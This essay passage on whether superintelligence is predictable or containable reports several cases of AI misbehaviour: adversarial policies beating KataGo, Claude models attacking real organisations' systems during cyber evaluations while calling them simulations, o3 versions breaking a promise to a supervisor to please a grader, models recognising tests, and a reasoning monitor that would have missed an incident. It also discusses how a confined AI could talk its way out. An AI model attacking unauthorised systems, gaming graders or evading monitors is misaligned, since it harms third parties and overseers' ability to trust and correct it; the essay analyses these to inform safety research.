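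Pieces do not convert into skill at a fixed rate. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) suggested that each point of material was worth roughly 70 rating points, counting a knight as 3 and a rook as 4.6. By that estimate, giving up a rook instead of a knight should lower Leela's rating by about 110 more points, but in the Jerusalem results the difference was nearer 200.

A big enough head start beats superior skill. One reader of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about fifteen normal games of chess, beat Leela after several attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. He thought a machine's superior search helps it much less when it has little to search. Late in the game, Leela had so few possible moves that he could check he was safe against each one.

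This suggests that restricting what a powerful machine can do might help more than outnumbering it. But a machine in the real world might start with almost nothing and acquire what it needed, whereas Leela can't persuade anyone to return its bishops or pay its opponent's pieces to change sides. A handicap that would be decisive in chess might therefore not last.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs' opponents

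Elo ratings place skill on a single scale, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C easily. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found an exception in the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their best attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, which was playing well above the level of any human, but the attacker lost to human amateurs.

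The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A human player would see the danger. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before it loses the ring. Searching more positions helps KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of fifty games when KataGo searched ten million positions before every move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer.

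One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and used the trick himself without a computer's help. He won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked version of KataGo on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, it started winning again, taking 47% of its games with a slightly different ring.

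Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. A retrained attacker won up to 92% of its games against the first, which came from KataGo's developers. The second defence was nine rounds of training in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the final defender, then beat it in 81% of games. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which was also vulnerable to attacks using rings of stones. The defences made attacks harder, particularly when the defender searched more positions, but none stopped a freshly trained attacker.

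A forecast based on ratings can be badly wrong about a new kind of opponent. Before the attack on KataGo, thousands of games supported the prediction that a player too weak to beat amateurs had no chance against the program.

People looking for similar blind spots in a superintelligence may not have the advantages that KataGo's attackers had. The attackers practised for a huge number of games against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and they could look up the move it would play next. KataGo also doesn't learn from a defeat unless someone retrains it. If people could test a frozen copy of a dangerous machine for as long as they liked, they would have a good chance of finding a weakness. They would probably not get many tries against a machine that was already outside their control and could detect what they were doing. Such a blind spot could also cause a disaster if people had put the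 machine in charge of something important.

### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tries to prove Vinge's observation by contradiction. He argues that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. Since a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, he concludes that nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

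This is the Deep Blue argument again, and it works only for predicting all of a system's decisions. A far less intelligent person can easily predict many of the individual decisions. If a chess player has only one legal move, a beginner knows what it will be. If someone asks a truthful superintelligence what 17 times 24 is, it will answer 408.

The proof therefore doesn't rule out reliable predictions about the decisions that matter most to people. Suppose a superintelligence always shut down when its operators asked. The operators could predict that decision every time and still have no idea how it would prove a theorem or design a drug. Whether anyone can build such a machine is a hard question that the definition of superintelligence doesn't answer.

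Yampolskiy claims only that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions. He accepts that they could do better than chance, and thinks they can often predict its general behaviour. But he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible for ever, which doesn't follow. Nobody can predict what move a properly working chess program will make, but its programmers can be sure that the move will be legal. Safety requires the same kind of guarantee, that the machine will stay within certain bounds whatever it does. Such a guarantee may be out of reach for other reasons, chiefly that nobody has managed to write down the bounds.

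### The argument from computability

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. Its argument relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly for every program.

To see why, suppose someone had written a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program runs for ever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so it wasn't perfect.

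Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a checker that determines whether a program will harm people. They then describe a program that first runs another program in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and harms people if that inner program ever stops. The whole program is harmful exactly when the inner program stops. A perfect harm checker could therefore solve the halting problem, because it could determine whether any program used as the inner program ever stops. Since no program can solve the halting problem, there is no perfect harm checker.

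"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained: Lessons from Computability Theory" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. It concludes that no procedure could be guaranteed to contain it.

The theorem is correct, but it concerns a checker that has to be right about every possible program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, engineers only need a method that works for the program they have designed.

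Suppose a program tests possible counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis one after another and launches a missile if it finds one. Nobody could have proved this program harmless until November 2026, when Alpöge, working with Claude, found a proof that no counterexample exists. Turing's result still holds, but it never implied that this particular program could not be proved harmless.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very demanding definition of containment, which requires a control system to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. The halting problem doesn't rule out a more cautious system that runs only programs it has proved harmless. Such a system would reject many harmless programs, perhaps including most of the useful ones, but it would never run a harmful one.

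Real computers also have limited memory, unlike the idealised machines in Turing's proof. A machine with limited memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle a larger computer could always find out which. This is impractical because 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The more serious problem is that even tiny programs can be very hard to analyse. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of "busy beavers", very small programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. At the time of their paper, mathematicians didn't know whether about forty programs with only five internal states would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024, again by dealing with particular programs. But programs with six states can run for more than 10<sup>36,534</sup> steps before stopping,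 and a modern AI system is vastly more complicated.

CSER suggests that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. This answer was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because AI companies now sell systems built mainly to write and run programs. CSER also considers it a major source of risk that programs can be unpredictable in practice even when they are predictable in theory. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might make the chance of error as small as anyone wanted, though never zero. People already live with risks like that when they use everyday software that nobody has proved safe.

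The two impossibility arguments rule out certainty about every action, or about every possible program, but they do not show that a superintelligence must be uncontrollable.

### Options the weaker side never considered

A chess player who lost to Deep Blue may not have understood why it moved its bishop, but he knew the move was possible because the rules define every legal move. Outside a game, nobody has a list of the possible actions.

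A system is cognitively uncontainable if people can't think of all the options it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* also describes a strong form, in which the system succeeds by using facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand how cold water from a river could help. But if they saw a drawing of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would work, because they wouldn't know how compressing a gas and letting it expand changes its temperature.

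Actions outside a game's rules may also affect its outcome. No machine can beat a competent person at tic-tac-toe within the rules. But suppose it found a way to use its circuits as a radio transmitter, reached the internet and offered a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. The rules would not prevent this, because they only cover what happens on the board.

Vinge used the same idea to argue against locking up a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house, with limited access to the outside world, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. As with the chess prediction, he was confident about the outcome but didn't say what the advice would be.

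He may be too confident. A prisoner with a million years to think still can't walk through a wall. Masters who never followed the prisoner's advice would be safe from it, but they would also have no reason to keep the prisoner. The remaining danger depends on how many unknown options there are.

Yampolskiy collects arguments for and against expecting a more intelligent mind to have many options unknown to humans. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated what people in the twentieth could do, and it would be odd if the present generation were the first to know the complete truth about the world. Human psychology also seems likely to contain many surprises. On the other hand, people understand some things very well. Chemists know enough about atoms to be sure that no ordinary chemical reaction will turn lead into gold, whoever designs it. And if physics allowed travel faster than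 light, it would be even harder to explain why no aliens have arrived.

The comparison with the tenth century is weaker for physics than for most other subjects. Medieval scholars had tested very few of their beliefs about matter, while modern physicists have checked some of theirs to ten decimal places. Nobody has tested theories of persuasion, politics or computer security nearly as well. A superintelligence would be more likely to surprise people by finding a new way to influence them, or a flaw in their software, than by breaking a known law of physics.

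Unexpected behavior alone is poor evidence that a machine is more intelligent than its makers. Arbital notes that a system less capable than people overall might still search among options that people rarely consider. KataGo's attackers did this.

### What stays predictable

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in a comment on Vinge's essay that Yampolskiy quotes, called it "ridiculous" to say that nobody can make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI. He suggested starting with what physics rules out. For example, even a superintelligence could not get a signal from Earth to Mars in less than three minutes.

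Physics also limits how much any mind can foresee. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres and at least 5 centimetres from the next. Because the bumpers are curved, a small error in the ball's position grows at every bounce by a factor of at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5, and so after N bounces by a factor of at least 5<sup>N</sup>. An error the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, becomes at least 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces. That is more than a bumper's radius, so the ball could miss a bumper it was predicted to hit in the middle.

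More intelligence doesn't solve this problem. Measuring the ball a thousand times more precisely would let someone predict only about four more bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents measurements that precise. But as Heninger points out, good pinball players hardly ever need to predict a chaotic ball. They catch it with the flippers and aim it up ramps where they know what it will do. A superintelligence could similarly choose plans that don't depend on the weather or the stock market.

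Instrumental convergence offers another way to predict a mind whose goals are unknown. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine. People might recognise pipes and superconducting cables and work out that the machine collected and distributed energy, without knowing what the energy was for. Yampolskiy quotes Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But Gallow and Tarsney showed that predictions like this depend on which goals are common and how much power is within reach, so they are much less certain than the limit set by the speed of light.

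Bostrom thought that people who knew a superintelligence's values might be able to predict roughly what the world would look like, because the superintelligence would have great power to make the world match those values. He suggested that people could infer its values from those of whoever built it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't reliably get the goals they train for. If so, people can't reliably infer the machine's values this way.

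Yudkowsky also thinks that design can make a more intelligent system predictable. He and Marcello Herreshoff wrote that people may be able to foresee the consequences of running such a system by inspecting how it works. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, knew it would try to win because they had written the procedure it used to compare positions. Nobody writes out a trained network's aims in this way. Its developers can still test it, but KataGo passed years of tests before anyone discovered its problem with rings.

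A superintelligence would have the same difficulty if it wanted to build a more intelligent successor. According to Arbital, it would have to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor would do. A machine that cared about its goals might therefore delay replacing itself until it knew how to pass them on. This would make an intelligence explosion slower than Good imagined, unless the machine was careless or was competing with careless ones.

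### Unpredictable and certain to kill everyone?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can foresee how a superintelligence would act, yet they called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This can look like a contradiction, because the title is a prediction about where that behaviour would lead.

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster is right to expect to lose, even though he doesn't know how it will happen. So it is possible in principle to predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. But the beginner knows that his opponent is trying to beat him, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be trying to defeat humans.

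The probability that a machine destroys humanity in a conflict is the probability that it pursues something incompatible with human survival, multiplied by the probability that it then succeeds. Suppose its advantage is so large that the second probability is 99%. The result is then about 94% if the first probability is 95%, and about 10% if the first is 10%. Vingean uncertainty supports confidence only about the second probability, but here the result depends almost entirely on the first.

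Some people argue that a machine with unpredictable goals would almost certainly choose a future that doesn't suit humans. Nobody can predict which numbers will win a lottery, but anyone can be confident that a particular ticket will lose, because the chance of winning is about one in 14 million when players choose six numbers out of 49. Perhaps a future that suits humans is likewise only one of millions of possible futures.

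This reasoning works for a lottery because every combination is equally likely. A machine's possible goals are not equally likely, because developers choose training that makes some likelier than others. The training may not work well enough, but anyone who argues this is making a claim about training, and is claiming to know something about the machine's goals.

Unpredictability can also count against a confident forecast of doom. One reason to expect a machine to kill people is that they might interfere with it or build a rival. The more options the machine has that nobody has thought of, the more likely it is that some would remove these threats without killing anyone. Someone who says that the machine could escape from any prison by means we can't imagine should not be sure that it would have to kill people to protect itself. A defender of the forecast could reply that a completely indifferent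 machine has no reason to prefer the gentler way. That is true, but the forecast then depends again on the assumption that the machine is indifferent to people.

If nobody can know what a superintelligence would do, nobody has grounds for saying that it will probably be harmless, so unpredictability is not a reason to dismiss the danger. Vinge thought that human models would stop working when superhuman minds arrived, and he still listed the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility. He did not say how likely it was, which fits his view better than confidence in either extinction or safety.

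Anyone who gives a probability should be able to say what would change it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a machine is dangerous, and a 50% chance that it will do something strange in the next month. If a strange action would raise their estimate of the danger to 60%, a month without one must lower it to 40%, because the two equally likely results have to average to the current 50%. They can't raise the estimate if the machine acts strangely and also raise it if the machine acts normally, on the grounds that it must be hiding something.

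## What present AI systems show about concern for humans and predictability

Today's AI systems are not superintelligent, so their behavior can't show directly how a superintelligence would treat people, but it does show what current training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers don't get the goals they train for, while Heylighen thinks language models pick up human values from human writing. Experiments can test both claims, at least for existing models.

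No present model could take over the world, so none has had to choose between people's welfare and something it could seize for itself. A model may treat people well partly because it can't do much else. Bad behaviour isn't decisive evidence either, since some of it comes from mistakes that a more capable system wouldn't make.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), is the best-known attempt to measure what models value. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked each model which it would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick the first.

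Choices like these can be turned into scores, much as chess ratings come from the results of games. Each outcome gets an average score μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model prefers x to y is:

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the standard bell-curve function that converts a distance into a probability. If the square root equals 1 and x is one point ahead, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

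No set of scores can fit the answers of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Choosing by coin flip would produce a loop like this in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1% of groups, and scores generally fit the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

Mazeika and colleagues then worked out how many lives in one country a model treated as equal to one life in another. They fitted a curve, a ln N + b, to the scores for saving N lives in each country. The number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is then:

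N = e<sup>(b<sub>Japan</sub> − b<sub>US</sub>) / a<sub>US</sub></sup>

For OpenAI's GPT-4o, N was about ten. Measured the same way, GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

The ten-to-one figure comes from a fitted curve, not from a trade GPT-4o ever offered, and the exponential makes it sensitive to small changes in the b values. If a<sub>US</sub> is 1, a gap of 2.3 between the two b values gives ten American lives for one Japanese life, and a gap of 1.6 gives five.

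The results also depend on the wording of the question, which had the models compare "observations about the state of the world". News that doctors saved someone in a poor country might be better news about the world than the same news from a rich one, even if both lives count equally. Rewording the question greatly weakened GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities. Letting models reason before answering also brought the exchange rates much closer to one.

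*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how far such values depend on what a model is doing. Five models made choices between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no particular task. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between settings, and the rankings agreed at 0.96 on average, where 1 means identical.

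The details were much less stable. The ratio between two outcomes' scores typically differed by a factor of 2.47 from one setting to another. This may exaggerate the instability, because ratios vary widely when one score is close to zero, but even the rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other settings.

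Saving lives stayed near the top in every setting, but OpenAI presumably didn't want GPT-4o to value people differently by nationality or to put itself ahead of them. This looks more like the distorted concern that Grace's comparison with image models suggested than like complete indifference. The models' views on power were similarly mixed. Larger models were more opposed to AI gaining power by force, but they were also more opposed to having their own preferences reversed.

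These scores matter only if they predict what a model does when a choice requires giving something up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores in the same way and reported a gap between them and the models' behaviour. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that models rarely had coherent preferences when the trade-offs concerned matters specific to AI. Both results are reasons to be less alarmed by GPT-4o's exchange rates and less reassured by its preference for saving lives over money.

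### Animals on the boat and in the field

Models' answers to dilemmas about animals can begin to show whether they have learned from human writing that humans matter, that anyone who can reason matters, or that the most intelligent beings matter most.

*Speciesism in AI* (2025) gave models dilemmas about sinking boats that psychologists had already given to adults and children. The models almost always saved one human rather than many dogs or pigs. They favoured humans more strongly than adults do, and far more strongly than children. All three rules predict this, because dogs and pigs are not human and are also less intelligent than people.

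A more informative set of dilemmas described a human and a chimpanzee who both needed treatment for a disease, and varied how mentally capable each was. The 296 Americans who answered chose the human regardless of either one's mental capacity. The models clearly diverged from this pattern and seemed to give more weight to mental capacity than to species.

This could be good or bad for humans, depending on whether the models were applying a threshold or a scale. People would be above a threshold, such as the one Buchanan applies to persons, however intelligent machines became. On a scale, a superintelligence would rank above people, just as a gifted chimpanzee ranked above a less capable human. Researchers could learn more by having a model choose between two people of very different ability, and then between a person and a more intelligent machine. A model applying a threshold would choose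 each of the two people about equally often.

These choices are all hypothetical. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing actual behavior with HarvestBench, a simulation in which a model directs two tractors harvesting corn. The model's goal doesn't mention animals. When an animal blocks the route, the autopilot stops and the model must choose whether to drive over it, which carries no penalty, or swerve, which uses extra fuel.

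This is almost a literal version of the butterfly comparison. The most careful of the nine models killed 0.4% of the animals, and the least careful killed 98.8%. All nine competently avoided rocks that would have damaged the tractors, so they killed the animals by choice. More capable models did not consistently kill fewer animals. When the instructions included no moral expectations, the models killed the animals almost every time.

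The results show no pattern by capability, which is weak evidence for the orthogonality thesis and against the hope that intelligence brings concern for others. The 0.4% result is still encouraging because it shows that developers can produce a system that will give up fuel to spare creatures its goal leaves out. It is harder to say whether that concern comes from the model or its instructions, but the effect of removing the moral expectations suggests that much of it comes from the instructions.

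Increasing the fuel needed to swerve until each model stopped swerving would help to answer this, especially if the instructions contained no reminder. Christiano's argument that a very slight concern would keep humans alive similarly depends on how much an AI would give up to spare them. But a tractor simulation can't show whether a model that uses an extra litre of fuel to spare a rabbit would give up a galaxy to spare humanity.

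### Break-ins during safety tests

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, covers four incidents in which Claude models got into the computer systems of real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Each model was looking for a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine.

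Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the incidents in July. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, because Claude regularly described the real internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now blamed biased reasoning, which led the models to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

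In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. To test what the model believed, Anthropic showed fresh copies the same evidence piece by piece, without the history of the task. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers reran the incident with clearer signs that it was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

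An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised, partway through an attack, that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised from the start that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed it to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in these incidents and no goal beyond the assigned task, but that doesn't show that the models made an innocent mistake. If Mythos 5 had only been wrong about where it was, clearer evidence should have changed its actions, not just its statements about possible harm. But a completely indifferent machine would have continued even when it was certain.

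The behaviour fits best with a weak concern that gives way to the task, and a convenient belief makes it easier for that concern to give way. People who want to build on a meadow can similarly find it easy to believe that nothing rare lives there. The behaviour is closer to how people treat monarch butterflies than to pure error or pure indifference.

The concern Opus 4.7 showed may not have been for people. It responded to signs that it lacked permission, and a model that stops because it lacks permission might do great harm if it thought it had permission. Developers could check by varying harm and permission separately, using an authorised attack that would clearly hurt someone and an unauthorised one that would hurt nobody.

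Developers do not intend any of this. They train models to be honest, avoid harming people and accept human oversight, and this training has effects. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias even in situations the training did not cover. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in a test that was not part of the training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

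An optimist could say that this is a known fault, which developers can study openly and are already reducing. A pessimist could say that 30% is still a lot, and that Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of anything this serious. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The misconfiguration was not essential either, since Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

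Anthropic has since added tests modelled on the incidents, so better scores on those tests will be weaker evidence than before. An independent investigation by METR may establish more about the four cases. The most useful evidence on the broader question would be how new models behave in situations nobody anticipated when training them.

### Doing what the grader wants

In much of its training, a model attempts tasks and another program, the grader, scores the results. Developers want the model to learn to do the tasks well, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. The two look exactly the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

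Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

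The researchers then had the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and gave it a task that it could complete only by using that tool. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, the model's behaviour differed by 16 percentage points depending on what it believed about its grader. Later in training, the difference was 78 points. When the model believed honesty would score well, the later version was more honest than the early one, so someone who tested it only under that belief would have concluded that training had made it more trustworthy.

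The trend also appeared in trivial choices of coding style, where versions from later in training increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over users'. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a late version that answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, after noticing a stray piece of text suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers.

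These versions of o3 were never released to the public, and the results come from one company's training run, so they don't show how strong the tendency is in finished products. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* also offers a reason not to worry too much, suggesting that a preference for reward may take little to satisfy. A model whose only goal is a high score is easier to satisfy than one that aims to control the planet, and developers could give it the score in return for safe behaviour.

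But a model that behaves well only to get a high grade has no such reason to do so when nobody is grading. It might also seek approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, and then it would keep pursuing that aim even after getting a high score. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to grow as companies do more of this kind of training. Repeating the experiment on finished models, after safety training, would show whether that training removes the sensitivity to the grader or only teaches the model that graders reward honesty.

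### When a model suspects a test

Reward-seeking makes good test results less informative. Suppose a company thinks its new model is equally likely to be honest for the right reasons or only to please graders. If honest models always pass a test and reward-seekers pass half the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is honest for the right reasons from a half to two-thirds. If reward-seekers can recognise the test and always pass it, a pass leaves the chance at a half.

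Some models can recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues trained beliefs into o3 partly because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In simpler tests, some models identified the stated preference as a trap and sided with the user or with OpenAI. One explained that graders would reward this. The researchers expect the problem to get worse as models become more aware of their situation.

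A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a copy of the incident, they took harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

A model that does harm only in simulations does no real harm, but this is reassuring only if the model can reliably tell simulations from real use. Mythos 5 did not do so, though it may have been able to. More realistic tests would help, as would records of how models behave in ordinary use. Researchers could also change what a model believes about being watched, as Højmark and colleagues did with the grader, and see how much its behaviour changes. If it hardly changed, a good test result would be a fairly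 reliable sign of good behaviour outside tests.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

People have also tried to predict how capable AI systems would become, and these predictions are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a range of forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

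Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, 28 years earlier.

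Other forecasts were much better. Epoch AI checked a survey that asked for forecasts of AI progress by the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%, but respondents were 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity challenges. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, were right to expect little effect on employment and the wider economy so far.

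Nearly all the misses on Todd's list also happened because AI improved faster after 2024 than before. He says he had expected progress to fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He had also not fully appreciated that on a curve like this, going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%. He thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025.

If so, progress was predictable and people were using the wrong method, which is the more hopeful interpretation. But better trend lines won't fix overconfidence, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini found when he asked people for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On how well AI would do in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so different that no result could have fallen within more than half of them. People who expected fast progress were overconfident too.

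A pessimist would add that if AI systems are helping to build their successors, even a small error in the date could take away most of the time people had counted on to prepare. If the forecasts made since late 2025 also turn out to be much too slow, even though the forecasters knew about the earlier mistakes, it would be unwise to count on much warning before machines overtake the best human experts.

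None of these forecasts was about what goals AI systems would have. Someone could have predicted every benchmark score correctly and still not have expected Mythos 5 to attack real companies.

### An exponent of 9/4

A mathematical result from 2026 shows that experts can be wrong about what is possible, even on a precise question they have studied for decades. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) is one of the most common operations in computing. The ordinary method takes about n<sup>3</sup> steps for two n-by-n matrices.

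In 1969 Volker Strassen found a faster way to multiply two n × n matrices. If each matrix is cut into four blocks, the ordinary method requires eight block multiplications, and Strassen's requires seven. Repeating this inside each block lowers the exponent of n in the number of operations from log<sub>2</sub> 8, which is 3, to log<sub>2</sub> 7, or about 2.81. By 2024 mathematicians had lowered it to about 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n<sup>2</sup> entries, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

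The exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). On October 2, OpenAI released a proof that methods with an exponent of 2.25 exist. On November 24, it released another proof that no method can do better, with the exponent checked in Lean. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n<sup>2.25</sup> is ten times n<sup>2</sup>, though the result counts steps in theory and won't make today's computers faster.

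The first proof is an example of an option that the weaker side had not found. People had looked for better methods for over fifty years, and OpenAI's models found one that went well beyond theirs. The second proof, by contrast, sets a limit that applies to every mind, as the speed of light does. People can therefore predict with certainty that no superintelligence will ever multiply large matrices with an exponent of 2.

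Human mathematicians also understood the first proof quickly. By October 27, Shpilka (2026) had written an *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4*, with an explicit algorithm. Three days later, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave an independent proof that constructs the method, whereas OpenAI's proof had shown only that one exists. This is a much better outcome than that of the Riemann proof, whose 17 million lines nobody has read, and it suggests that people can sometimes understand a superhuman discovery within weeks and even improve on it.

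They could do so because OpenAI published the argument. A machine using a discovery against people would not publish it first, and four weeks would be a long time in a conflict. The second proof is also harder to follow, because it runs to 111 pages and depends on other new papers. No specialist had publicly assessed it by the end of November.

The surprise does not mean that experts are usually wrong. Most mathematicians correctly expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true and VP to differ from VNP. A better test would be to ask specialists how confident they are about many open problems before AI settles them. If about nine in ten of the answers they call 90% likely turn out right, their judgement about what a more intelligent machine could discover deserves some trust, at least in mathematics. Persuasion and computer security would need separate tests, because experts in those fields have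 far less proof to go on.

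## Whether the risk is comparable to that of nuclear weapons

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling for the prevention of human extinction by AI to be "a global priority" and naming pandemics and nuclear war as dangers of the same kind. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and three heads of AI companies: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

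The sentence makes a weaker claim than it seems to, because two dangers can both deserve priority without being equally likely or equally deadly. Elon Musk had gone further in August 2014, when he recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, went further when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote: "No other human activity poses this level of danger," according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found replies like Hubinger's more shocking than the resignation. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that others saw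 Hubinger's post as a public relations blunder, or as fear marketing weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

AI could be comparable to nuclear weapons in how many people it might kill, in how likely it is to kill them, or in the kind of control it needs. The comparison is much stronger for some of these than for others.

### How many people each could kill

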